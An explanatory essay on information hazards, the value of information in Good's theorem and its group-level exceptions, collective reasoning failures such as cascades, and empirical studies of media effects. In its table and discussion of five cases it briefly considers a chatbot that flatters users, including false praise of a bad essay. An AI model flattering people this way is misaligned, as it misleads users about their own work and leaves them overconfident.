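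Memetic downside risks overlap with information hazards, but each category includes cases that the other doesn't. The genome of a lethal virus is an information hazard even if the first person to read it never passes it on. Convergence Analysis suggests that the claims of alternative medicine may have spread because they are simpler and more impressive than those of mainstream medicine. If so, they pose a memetic downside risk but not an information hazard, because they are false. The cancer report fits both categories because publishing a true and careful statement creates the risk, even though the harm comes from a false version of it. Convergence Analysis calls many of its claims speculative and asks for evidence on how often ideas change in these ways and how often the changes do harm.

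### Propaganda that mixes true and false

Propaganda usually contains some facts, and they may influence people more than the lies do. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who found that unflagged Facebook content encouraging doubts about COVID-19 vaccines had 46 times the impact of false posts flagged by fact-checkers. The unflagged content included factual stories from respectable newspapers, such as one about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Unflagged content isn't necessarily true, so the figure doesn't directly compare truth with falsehood, but it suggests that a definition covering only false statements would miss much of the harm.

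Bostrom's definition covers the story about the doctor. The story could be an ideological hazard, since most readers did not know how many healthy unvaccinated people die in any two weeks. He notes that providing more information may be the best response to such a hazard. Someone who spread the story to frighten people would also be spreading malinformation.

A report of an invented massacre is different because it is false. Yet Bostrom's scripture example seems to offer a way to include it. The man who drinks sea water is harmed by learning what the scripture says, which is a true fact about the scripture. Similarly, it is true that a certain newspaper reported a massacre, and a reader who believes everything in that newspaper could be harmed by learning this. By this reasoning, any lie from a trusted source would count as an information hazard, so requiring the information to be true would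 exclude almost nothing.

A sensible way to avoid this is to look at what the speaker asserts. A scholar who quotes the verse about sea water correctly claims only that the scripture contains it, while the newspaper falsely claims that the massacre happened. This preserves Bostrom's distinction, but he would then classify a propaganda campaign sentence by sentence, even if the campaign worked because readers took the true and false parts together.

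Müller's categories don't fit propaganda well either. He excludes political opinion from his dangerous category, and would let even al-Qaeda defend its views on a website as long as it did not publish bomb-making instructions. Propaganda could still count as corrupting if it made people crueler, or as a known falsehood if its author was lying. Memetic downside risks include false ideas but not intended harm, so they would cover an exaggerated rumor but not propaganda that had the effect a ministry intended.

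### Can a medium be an information hazard?

Bostrom compared television with opiates in his discussion of distraction and temptation hazards. He thought that future "hyper-stimuli", such as immersive virtual worlds, might be enormously addictive, and that information delivered to the senses in certain ways could act like a drug. If he is right, the danger depends on how material is presented and how much of it people take in, so a false program could be as harmful as a true one.

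A footnote in Bostrom's paper contains an even clearer exception to the rule about truth. In 1997 a Japanese television cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital. Bostrom gives this as a real example of a sensation that harms the person who experiences it. A flashing light is neither true nor false, so his catalogue is broader than his definition, which covers only true information.

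Infrastructure misuse hazards might also include media. The formal definition requires the system to serve a harmful purpose, as a surveillance database does when a dictator uses it. A social media feed that ranks posts by how likely people are to react to them fits less well, because its purpose is to hold people's attention and sell advertising. But Bostrom introduces these hazards more loosely, as harm caused by a system working as intended, which would cover the feed if it is harmful. He also mentions an email program so badly designed that users accidentally send replies to everyone they know, and he isn't sure whether to call this a failure or a misuse.

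A medium spreads information but is not itself information, so calling it an information hazard stretches the term. It can create information hazards, for example by drawing attention to one true story or burying another. Stretching the term does little harm as long as nobody treats the accepted cases as support for the new one. A virus genome, for example, is dangerous because of what someone could build with it, which is no reason to think that a feed is dangerous.

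Some evidence suggests that a medium can have the same pattern of costs and benefits as collectively destructive information. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which college students had real incentives to say how much they valued TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure the students benefited from the platforms, but counting the costs to non-users made the result negative. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the work, puts the number of students at more than 1,000 and explains that people can feel pressured to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist. The harm is to the students' welfare as they judge it, and the experiments do not show whether the platforms made anyone reason worse.

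Researchers who study AI have mostly used "information hazard" for a narrower problem. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition but applies it to models that leak or correctly infer sensitive facts. Its examples include Lee Luda, a chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The paper puts false answers, and the loss of shared trust they might cause, under misinformation harms, and the manipulation of users who trust a chatbot under a third heading. Most of the harm that people fear language models might do to public reasoning therefore falls outside this paper's category of information hazards.

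### The definitions on five cases

| Case | Information hazard (Bostrom) | Knower-harming | Collectively destructive | "Dangerous" (Müller) | "Corrupting" (Müller) | Memetic downside risk (Convergence Analysis) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallpox genome | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, outside a circle of experts | No | No, it is harmful unchanged |
| Spoiler | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
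| Fabricated atrocity story | No, it is false | No, it is false | No, it is false | No | Possibly, if it makes people cruel | Only for unintended effects of retelling |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Only in the loose sense | Some of the posts | Similar pattern, but no single fact | No | Possibly | It may favor harmful versions of ideas |
| Chatbot that flatters | Only if the praise is true | If the praise is true and does harm | No | No | Possibly | No, nothing has to spread |

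The definitions give clear answers for the genome and the spoiler, the kinds of case they were meant to cover. Three definitions, including the one in Yudkowsky's reply to Taylor, exclude the atrocity story because they cover only true information.

The chatbot is the hardest case to classify. Bostrom says that a good score in a trivia quiz, though true and slightly informative, can make a conceited person more conceited. Accurate praise from a chatbot could also be a biasing hazard. Praise for a bad essay is false, so it doesn't count as an information hazard, although it may make the writer just as overconfident. Yudkowsky's test is difficult to apply for a different reason, which is that few people would ask the chatbot to stop.

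None of these columns gives a definition that fits the claim that ideas or media can weaken a society. For that claim, the harm must fall on collective reasoning, the way many people gather, test and combine beliefs to reach decisions. The material may be true, false or mixed, and the harm may be intended or not. Collectively destructive information comes closest in where the harm falls, but it must be true and benefit each person who has it. An atrocity story may benefit only its author. Memetic downside risks include both true and false ideas but exclude deliberate harm.

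Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to explain what it would mean for a society to reason worse and show that a particular medium or idea has this effect. Taylor's question about who stands to gain also applies, because people who lose a political argument have a motive to say that their society can no longer think.

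## Can true information leave people worse off on balance?

Jessica Taylor proved that an ideally rational individual can never expect to lose by learning something, but her proof only covers one person deciding alone. Economists have worked out several cases in which true information leaves a whole group worse off, though most require quite specific conditions.

### Why free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker

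The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of the proof in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains the puzzle with Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can work out Eclipse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, or from that fact and many others. Each calculation may be correct given its evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second.

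Good's answer was that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well. Suppose that someone can make a free observation before choosing what to do. In symbols:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ U(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ U(a)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of an act a, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each Eₖ is a possible result of the observation, and U(a | Eₖ) is the expected utility of the act once that result is known. On the left, the person sees the result and then picks the best act for it, while on the right she picks one act without looking.

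The left side can't be smaller, because she could ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. Choosing separately for each result can only match that or improve on it. The two sides are equal when some single act is best whatever she sees. Taylor's version reaches the same conclusion from the fact that an average of maximums is never less than the maximum of the averages. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931.

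For example, suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and a woman rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting soaked at 5. Without a forecast, she should carry the umbrella, because leaving it at home means an average inconvenience of 1.5 rather than a certain 1. With a perfect forecast, she carries it only when it is going to rain, and her average inconvenience falls to 0.3.

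A forecast that is right 80% of the time on both rainy and dry days still reduces the expected cost to 0.68. On 6% of days, though, it will wrongly predict dry weather, and she will get soaked because she checked it. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which only concerns what she can expect beforehand. If the forecast is right just 60% of the time, she should take the umbrella whatever it predicts, so it is worth nothing to her.

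The theorem assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort and does not affect the weather. It also assumes that she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the best act.

### Insurance and the timing of news

A person can always ignore what she learns, but she can't make other people ignore that she knows it. Bostrom gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver might benefit from wearing a blindfold, because he then can't rely on swerving at the last moment, and an opponent who realizes this has a reason to give way. Being able to see is a disadvantage only because of how the other driver responds to it.

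In chicken, the opponent is more likely to win if the driver can see, but with insurance, information can leave both sides worse off. Suppose one of two farmers, each equally likely, will get a harvest of 100 and the other will get nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of his wealth, so the first 50 matters more to him than the second. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each gets 50, for a utility of about 7.07.

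Now suppose that, before the farmers can sign the agreement, a public forecast reveals which of them will get the harvest. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share. One farmer will end up with a utility of 10 and the other with 0, so before the forecast each expects 5. A guaranteed share of 25 would give each the same utility, so each would give up as much as half of his insured share to prevent the forecast.

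The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the general argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He concluded that people who dislike risk would pay someone who knew the future not to reveal it before they had traded. But he thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news arrives, in which case the news does no harm.

Hirshleifer also pointed out that people can use information to produce more, and that this gain must be weighed against the harm. If the forecast told the farmers which field to work on, it might increase the harvest. But the harvest would have to double to 200 for the farmers to be as well off as they were with insurance and no forecast.

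Both farmers are worse off only from the point of view they had before the forecast, since the lucky one is glad of it afterward. Bostrom considers a related objection, that information which makes the future certain removes both the possibility of insurance and the need for it. He answers that insurance also moves money from fortunate people to unfortunate ones, who still need it after the uncertainty has gone. The farmer with no harvest, for example, still needs food.

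Later economists have looked for the conditions under which this harm outweighs the benefits. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, showed that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and their combined demand is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns all the wealth. That imaginary person is indifferent to the information, so an economist who modeled the economy that way could miss the harm. *The Two Faces of Information* deals with economies where people have no insurance contracts. Public information helps them protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to spread risk through trade, and the paper shows when the second effect is larger.

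Genetic testing is the most familiar practical worry of this kind. Bostrom imagines a country where people can learn their own health risks but the law keeps the results from insurers. People at high risk buy more insurance, premiums rise, and people at low risk drop out, which pushes premiums up again. He thinks genetic information is unlikely to destroy a health insurance market in this way, because much of people's health depends on other things.

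Hirshleifer found another source of loss when information is expensive to get. A trader who learns something first can make a large profit at others' expense, even if the knowledge does nothing for the community. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that their horse will win, and each expects to make $90 betting on it, they may share the cost and hold the race. Society then spends $95 more than the information is worth. Good's theorem assumes free information, so this example doesn't contradict it, but much research and news gathering isn't free.

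### Cooperation and meeting places

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects permanently, each can expect 30 points. A player who defects in the first round gets 5 points in that round but can expect only about 9 more.

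Now suppose someone truthfully announces at the start that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, cooperating can't bring either player any later benefit, so both defect. They can foresee this in the ninth round, so cooperating then gains them nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect throughout and end up with 10 points each. As Bostrom puts it, they have lost the benefit of their ignorance about how long the relationship would last.

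The harm depends on both players knowing the number of rounds and each expecting the other to follow the argument back to the first round. If only one player knew the number, she could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, scoring 32 points, and the other would still get 27. If both knew it but each expected the other to cooperate until near the end, both would still have reason to cooperate for most of the game. So the announcement most harms players who reason well and expect each other to do the same.

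These players' interests partly conflict, which fits Taylor's view that harm from information usually involves conflict. With her café example, she tries to show harm without conflict. If the two friends learn from the billboard about a second café just as good as the first, and each picks one at random, they will meet only half the time.

Taylor admitted that the cafés have to be about equally good, and also pointed out that the second café's owner could predict the harm only if he knew how the friends would compare the two. If he stayed silent only when he predicted harm, his silence would suggest that his café was about as good as the other. This last problem seems less serious, because friends who have never heard of his café can't notice his silence.

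The larger difficulty is that the friends could avoid the problem by sticking to the café they both knew first. If they could agree on this rule, the billboard couldn't hurt them, because they would in effect be one decision-maker with one goal, and Good's argument would apply to the pair. So people who want the same thing can lose from free information only if they fail to coordinate their response to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, agreeing to ignore the announcement would not be enough, because each player would still gain by breaking the agreement in the last round.

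### Public signals

The billboard and the forecast gave exact information, but much public information is honest but imprecise, such as an early estimate of economic growth. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, asked whether making such estimates more precise always helps. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures out of concern that errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

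In their model, many people each choose a number. They want it to be close to both the true state of the economy and the numbers others choose. An investor is in a similar position if she cares about both what a company is worth and what other investors will think it is worth. The parameter r, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people want to match others.

Everyone sees the same public estimate, and each person also has a private one. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a higher precision means smaller errors. If α is the precision of the public estimate and β that of each private one, a rational person will choose:

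[α × public estimate + (1 − r)β × private estimate] / [α + (1 − r)β]

Someone who cared only about the truth would weight the estimates by α and β. The factor (1 − r) reduces the weight on the private estimate because the public one also helps predict what other people will do. Someone whose private estimate is more optimistic than the public one should expect most others to be less optimistic, so she moves toward the public figure. Everyone else does the same, and any error in the public estimate has more influence than it should, even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning.

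Morris and Shin judge the result for society by how close people get to the truth, because in their model one person's gain from guessing what others will do is another's loss. More precise private estimates always help. A small improvement in the public estimate does harm if:

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

This can happen only if r is more than one half, meaning that people care more about matching others than about being right.

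In a comment with the same main title as the original, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) accepted the model but argued that its harmful case was very unlikely. The right-hand side of the condition is at most one eighth, which it reaches when r is three quarters. The table gives the model's results for that value of r, with the precision of each private estimate set to 1.

| Precision of public estimate | Weight people give it | Weight its precision justifies | Average squared error |
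| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No public estimate | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0.68 |

A very poor public estimate makes people's errors worse, but one as precise as the private estimates is clearly better than none. Svensson thought a central bank's figures would be at least that precise, since the bank spends far more on collecting and analyzing data than any private person. He cited research finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

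In their reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept his conclusions but give two reasons for caution. When r is close to 1, a public estimate has to be nearly as precise as the private ones to be better than no public estimate. The original model also assumes that everyone's errors are independent, which would be wrong if people shared a mistaken conventional wisdom.

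Morris and colleagues give an example in which a central bank has two sources of data, one of which contains an error that private estimates share. If that error is twice as large in the bank's data as in the private estimates, publishing the bank's best estimate leaves people with an average squared error of about 0.39. Publishing only the source with independent errors leaves them with 0.35, even though that source is less precise than the best estimate. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the shared error is the same size in both, in which case publishing the best estimate helps. Morris and colleagues conclude that this is an empirical question and that the answer depends on the context.

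Svensson's reply also depends on measuring how far each individual is from the truth. Morris and Shin consider a version that instead measures how far the average of everyone's choices is from the truth. Private errors tend to cancel out in an average, but an error in the public estimate shifts everyone's choices in the same direction. If a very large number of people made independent errors, their average would be almost exactly right without a public estimate, and adding one would make the average worse even if it were as precise as each private estimate. Morris and Shin call this version simplistic because private information in practice often comes from common sources.

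Later models have reached opposite conclusions about central banks. James and Lawler (2007) assumed that the bank also uses its information to set policy, and found that it should never disclose that information. Gosselin, Lotz and Wyplosz (2006), in *How Much Information Should Interest Rate-Setting Central Banks Reveal?*, took into account that a bank reveals something whenever it sets an interest rate, and found that full transparency is often best. The effect of disclosure on welfare also depends on whether society gains anything when people match each other's actions. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, therefore separate the question of whether people react more strongly to public information from the question of whether this is bad for society.

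### People who can't ignore what they learn

All these models assume that people reason perfectly. Suppose instead that the woman with the umbrella trusts forecasts too much. She hears the one that is right 60% of the time and leaves her umbrella at home whenever it predicts dry weather. Her expected cost is now 1.06, slightly more than the 1 it would be if she ignored the forecast.

Some people can't ignore information even when they know they should. In one experiment, a number from a wheel of fortune affected people's guesses even though it was obviously irrelevant. Bostrom explains that people start from whatever figure comes to mind and then adjust it too little. Temptation affects choices in a similar way. His example is a recovering alcoholic who comes across a vivid description of a wine, a 1990 Château Pétrus. The description may be accurate, but if it makes him more likely to drink,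 he has good reason to avoid reading it.

A defender of Good's theorem can say that the information in these cases wasn't free. Wheeler describes this as the traditional view, on which every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning. For the alcoholic, the cost of hearing the description is the effort of resisting the wine, or the consequences of drinking it. This defense saves the theorem, but we can then learn little from it about people for whom learning often has such costs.

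Good's theorem may not apply to people with imprecise beliefs, even if they reason carefully. For example, they might say only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that the theorem does not extend to such people, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

### How common the harmful cases are

Free information can harm a group on balance only if people respond to each other's knowledge in a way that harms them more than the information helps, or if some of them use it badly. People in any society constantly respond to each other and often reason badly, so Good's theorem almost never guarantees that a public fact will do good overall. A fact can still be useful without that guarantee, as most weather forecasts are.

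The mathematical examples suggest that it is fairly unusual for true information to harm everyone when people reason well. The forecast does so only if it arrives before the farmers can sign, and the café example requires the cafés to be almost equally good. If harm is judged by how close each person gets to the truth, a public estimate has to be very imprecise or share its errors with private ones. None of this work estimates how often these conditions occur in practice.

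Poor reasoning is much more common, but its overall effect on a society is harder to judge, partly because it depends on whether people's mistakes cancel out or all go in the same direction. A true report that misleads a thousand people could change the result of a vote if it misleads them all in the same way, but it may have little effect if their mistakes differ.

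## What would it mean for a society to reason worse?

A crowd's estimate can be accurate even when most of its members are wrong. The scientist Francis Galton had about 800 people independently guess the weight of an ox, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the median guess was within 1% of the real weight. The guesses that were too high had balanced those that were too low. If a well-known butcher had called out a bad guess first and the others had moved toward it, the median could have been well off, even though no one had become worse at judging cattle.

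A society can therefore reason worse without its members becoming less intelligent. Its members can even become better informed while their joint decisions get worse. A medium could cause this damage at any of several points in the process.

### The parts of collective reasoning

Collective reasoning, in which many people combine what they believe to reach decisions, has several parts. Suppose the residents of a town begin to suspect their tap water. They need independent observation, so that several people test the water and don't all rely on one laboratory. They need honest sharing, so that a chemist at the factory upstream reports what she finds. They need sound aggregation, so that the council gives a good test more weight than a rumor and counts the rumor only once even if ten people repeat it. They need correction of error, so that if the first test was faulty, people hear about it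 and change their minds. Finally, they need enough common ground to act, because a correct conclusion does little good if half the town refuses to believe it.

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, covers much of this as "epistemic security". A society is epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the ways it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. The researchers think hostile actors and well-meaning "blunderers" can interfere with decisions more easily than in the past. People also have so much information that important facts may not reach them, and those best at catching their attention benefit. Insular communities form quickly and reject challenges to their views, and new technology makes it harder to judge which sources to trust.

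Seger and colleagues developed these ideas in workshops on hypothetical crises, so their list describes ways a society could fail and doesn't measure how often societies fail in those ways. They also acknowledge that people in technologically rich societies have more access to information than ever.

In *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues (2021) draw on research into how groups behave, a field that also studies how fish form schools without a leader. Stephen Downes, summarizing the paper, lists the four changes that concern them: human networks have grown larger, their structure has changed, information travels through them with less distortion and is more often the same for everyone, and algorithms amplify some of it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want the study of collective behavior to become a "crisis discipline" like conservation biology, in which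 researchers advise on urgent problems before they fully understand them.

Their main argument, that nobody knows what these changes are doing, does not show that the changes do harm. When two critics urged people to shrink their networks immediately, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) answered in *Reply to Cheong and Jones* that hasty restructuring could itself cause a cascade of failures. They believe the changes are often harmful, but describe their paper as an attempt to raise the alarm.

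### Drivers who can see the cars ahead

Bostrom gives an example in which people reason sensibly and still fail together. Hundreds of rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival come to a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a dim memory of the way, and each memory has a 2/3 chance of being right. In thick fog, where nobody can see the car in front, each driver follows their own memory and about two thirds of them arrive.

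In clear weather, drivers can see which way the cars ahead turn, and the first two turn right. The third driver has a hunch that the festival is to the left, but the two drivers ahead presumably had hunches that it was to the right. His hunch cancels out one of theirs, which leaves one in favor of turning right, so he turns right. Every later driver reasons the same way. This is an information cascade, and if the first two drivers were wrong, nearly everyone goes the wrong way.

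Bostrom puts the chance of this at 1/9, which is the chance that the first two drivers are both wrong. But the first two may also disagree, in which case the third is in the same position as the first was, and a wrong cascade can still start later. Suppose that drivers follow their own hunch whenever the evidence is tied. Each new pair then has a 4/9 chance of both being right, a 1/9 chance of both being wrong, and a 4/9 chance of disagreeing and leaving the question open for the next pair. The chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore:

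(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

In a long line of cars, the average driver's chance of arriving rises from 2/3 in fog to 4/5 in clear weather, but the chance that nearly everyone fails to arrive rises from almost zero to 1/5. On average, a cascade starts after fewer than four drivers have followed their own hunches. The hunches of the hundreds of drivers behind them don't affect anyone's choice.

| What drivers know | Average driver's chance of arriving | Chance that nearly all get lost |
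| --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own hunch | 2/3 | Practically zero |
| Their hunch and the choices of the cars ahead | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Everyone's hunches | Nearly certain | Practically zero |

Whether the drivers are better off in clear weather depends on what they need. If each is going to a different party, they should prefer to see the cars ahead. In Bostrom's story, though, they are all going to the same festival, and the organizers cancel it if all the fans get lost. In fog, enough people arrive for it to start, and the rest can find it by following the music. A society might likewise accept a lower average outcome to avoid a one-in-five chance of a disaster that it can't undo.

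The last row of the table shows what would happen if the drivers could share their hunches by radio before anyone turned. They would have more information than in clear weather and would almost certainly find the festival. The cascade is harmful because drivers see what others chose but not how good their reasons were.

### Voters who share an adviser

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a theorem that explains why independence matters. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is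 right about 2% of the time.

Now suppose all 101 voters copy one adviser who is right 80% of the time. Each voter has become more accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because when the adviser makes a mistake, everyone makes it. A survey that tested people one at a time would show only the improvement in individual accuracy.

Not everyone has to copy for this to happen. If 20 of the 101 follow the adviser and the rest vote independently, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If 50 follow the adviser, the figure falls to 80%, because when the adviser is wrong, all of the other 51 have to be right to outvote the followers. Copying isn't always harmful, though, since an adviser who is right 99% of the time would be right more often than a majority of independent voters.

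Two of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, Albert Kao and Iain Couzin, have studied groups whose members use both shared and separate information. National Geographic gives the example of voters learning about a presidential candidate, who have separate information if they use different news sources and shared information if they all watch the same show on MSNBC. Couzin's team found that small groups are often the most accurate when members use both kinds of information, according to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Decision-Making*.

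A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each person has an even chance of relying on a television show that is right 60% of the time or on a separate source of their own that is right 70% of the time. One person alone is right 65% of the time, and a majority of five is right about 68% of the time. But a majority of 101 is right only about 60% of the time, which is worse than one person alone, because in a group that size the people who watched the show nearly always decide the result. The same arithmetic applies to any source that many people consult, including a chatbot.

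These models assume that a question has a correct answer that everyone wants to find, but people who vote on abortion or taxes often disagree about what is good. Still, the models show that we can't judge how well a group reasons from the accuracy of its members alone.

### The argument in premises

The claim that a medium or an idea can weaken a society depends on at least three premises:

1. A society's strength depends on how well it reasons collectively.
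2. The medium or idea makes its collective reasoning worse.
3. Gains elsewhere do not make up for the loss.

Someone who thinks this can be done on purpose needs two more:

4. An actor can cause the effect at will.
5. The actor can protect its own society from it.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk), defends a version of the first premise. She argues that a society needs to reason better as the risks it faces grow, so one that reasons as well as it ever did could still become unable to cope. Her argument doesn't require reasoning to be especially bad now or to get much worse.

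The COVID-19 pandemic shows why the premise is plausible. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom find it hard to imagine a louder or more united scientific response, yet it failed to mobilize political leaders and public opinion behind basic health measures. In their account, the knowledge existed, but society lacked enough common ground to act on it. The premise is weaker for tasks that a small group can do under orders. Stalin's government punished honest criticism but still tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

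The second premise is causal, so a decline that follows the arrival of a new medium isn't enough to establish it. A recession or a war might have made public reasoning worse anyway. The right comparison is with the same society without the medium, which nobody can observe directly.

The third premise gets less attention than it should. A medium that spreads rumors may also spread medical advice, help people find work, or expose officials who take bribes. In the festival example, seeing the cars ahead helps the average driver but also makes a shared disaster more likely, so people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the loss outweighs the gain.

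The last two premises are separate from the others. A medium might harm a society's reasoning in ways that nobody can control, in which case a hostile government could not use it as a weapon. And if that government's own citizens used the medium, it would harm their reasoning too.

### What one could measure

Researchers can measure each part of collective reasoning only indirectly.

| Part | Possible measure | Main weakness |
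| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent observation | Knowledge: how many people answer factual questions correctly | An average can rise while people's errors become more alike |
| Honest sharing | Trust in news, science and other people | Trust should fall if a source proves unreliable |
| Sound aggregation | Calibration: whether things that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time | It applies only to questions that events will clearly settle |
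| Correction of error | Policy error: how often governments adopt failing policies and how long they keep them | Failure may come from bad luck, or from interests that the policy serves |
| Common ground | Polarization: how far apart groups are in their beliefs, or how much they dislike each other | People may divide because one side has noticed an injustice |

Trust and polarization are the easiest measures to misread, because trust can fall and polarization can rise when people reason better, and both changes are usually called decline. An accurate report on bribery will probably lower trust in a city's government, but residents will be reasoning better. A country where everyone accepts slavery is less polarized on the subject than one with an abolitionist movement.

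Calibration comes closer to measuring reasoning itself, but someone can be perfectly calibrated and still tell us very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. A good test must therefore also measure whether forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

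Policy error is closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to judge, because we rarely know what would have happened under another policy. If a flood never comes, a government that prepared for it may still have made a better decision than one that did nothing and was lucky.

All of these measures may also fail to detect some damage in time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, quoted in the University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline, researchers argue* (2021), warn of "finite resilience followed by catastrophic, sudden, and often irreversible changes" in complex systems. If societies behave this way, steady figures for trust and knowledge are only mildly reassuring. But this also makes the claim hard to test, since someone could keep predicting a collapse however good the figures looked.

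### Judging a single false story

Another approach is to examine what particular items of false content could have done. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) does this for 112 items that the British charity Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. AI had a confirmed or possible role in all of them.

Their model has three criteria. The first is whether the item would leave a believer with a substantially false understanding, rather than wrong about a minor detail. The second is whether enough people believe it to bring about a particular harm. The third is whether those people have both the ability and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing similar claims many times. The model also requires earlier research showing that similar claims caused or contributed to similar effects in similar circumstances.

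According to one of the fake stories in the collection, people in Britain would be fined £750 for using their heating after 9pm. The story is plainly false, but that answers only the first question. The answers to the other two depend on whether it convinces enough people, who might, for example, sit in the cold to avoid the fine.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that 46 of the 112 items had a substantial potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as riots, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim and in 19 because the subject didn't matter. This is a useful correction to studies that only count how often people see false content, because people can see it without harm resulting.

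The results are judgments about potential harm, however, and don't show that 46 harms took place. Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the proportions may not hold for AI-generated content in general. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who examined the model found that it requires complex judgments, which different users might make inconsistently. The rule about earlier research keeps out speculation, but it could also exclude a kind of harm that nobody has studied yet.

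The model is also less suited to harm that doesn't come from any particular falsehood. It accounts for the effect of repeating similar claims, but it starts from false items, so it wouldn't apply to the festival example, where every driver sees only what is really there. To find out what a medium does to people, one has to compare those who had it with those who didn't.

### What television did

Television is a good test because it reached different places at different times. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) uses these differences in timing to study Mediaset, the private network that Silvio Berlusconi built in Italy in the 1980s, long before he entered politics. About half the population could receive it well by 1985, and nearly everyone could by the end of 1990.

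In the mid-1980s Mediaset devoted 63% of its airtime to light entertainment and 27% to films. The state broadcaster, RAI, devoted 34% to news and 22% to educational programs. Mediaset had no newscasts until 1991, so towns that received it early got several extra years of entertainment without any political coverage from the network.

Those towns might have been different to begin with. To account for this, Durante and colleagues estimated how strong each town's signal would have been without hills and other obstacles, and compared towns in the same small area whose actual reception differed because of the terrain. These differences in reception were unrelated to how the towns had voted in the past.

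Towns with early access to Mediaset gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote when he first ran in 1994, and the effect lasted through the 2008 election. By 2013 it had faded, but the same towns gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a different ideology. Among people who first received Mediaset before the age of 10, or at 55 or older, the effect was close to ten points.

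People who had access to Mediaset as children did worse as adults on tests of numeracy and literacy. This finding is more relevant here than votes for Berlusconi, which aren't evidence of poor reasoning and may have been cast for good reasons. The same people were also less interested in politics and less likely to join voluntary associations. Mediaset seems to have affected the older group differently. They grew attached to the network and later watched its newscasts, which favored Berlusconi, so their votes may reflect biased news more than any loss of ability.

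*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) found no such harm to ability in the United States. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied children born between 1948 and 1954, as television was spreading across the country. Some cities got television years later than others because the government stopped licensing new stations from September 1948 to April 1952 due to interference problems. Gentzkow and Shapiro used test scores from a 1965 national survey for more than 300,000 students in grades 6, 9 and 12. They compared students of different ages in the same area, some of whom had grown up with television for more of their early childhood.

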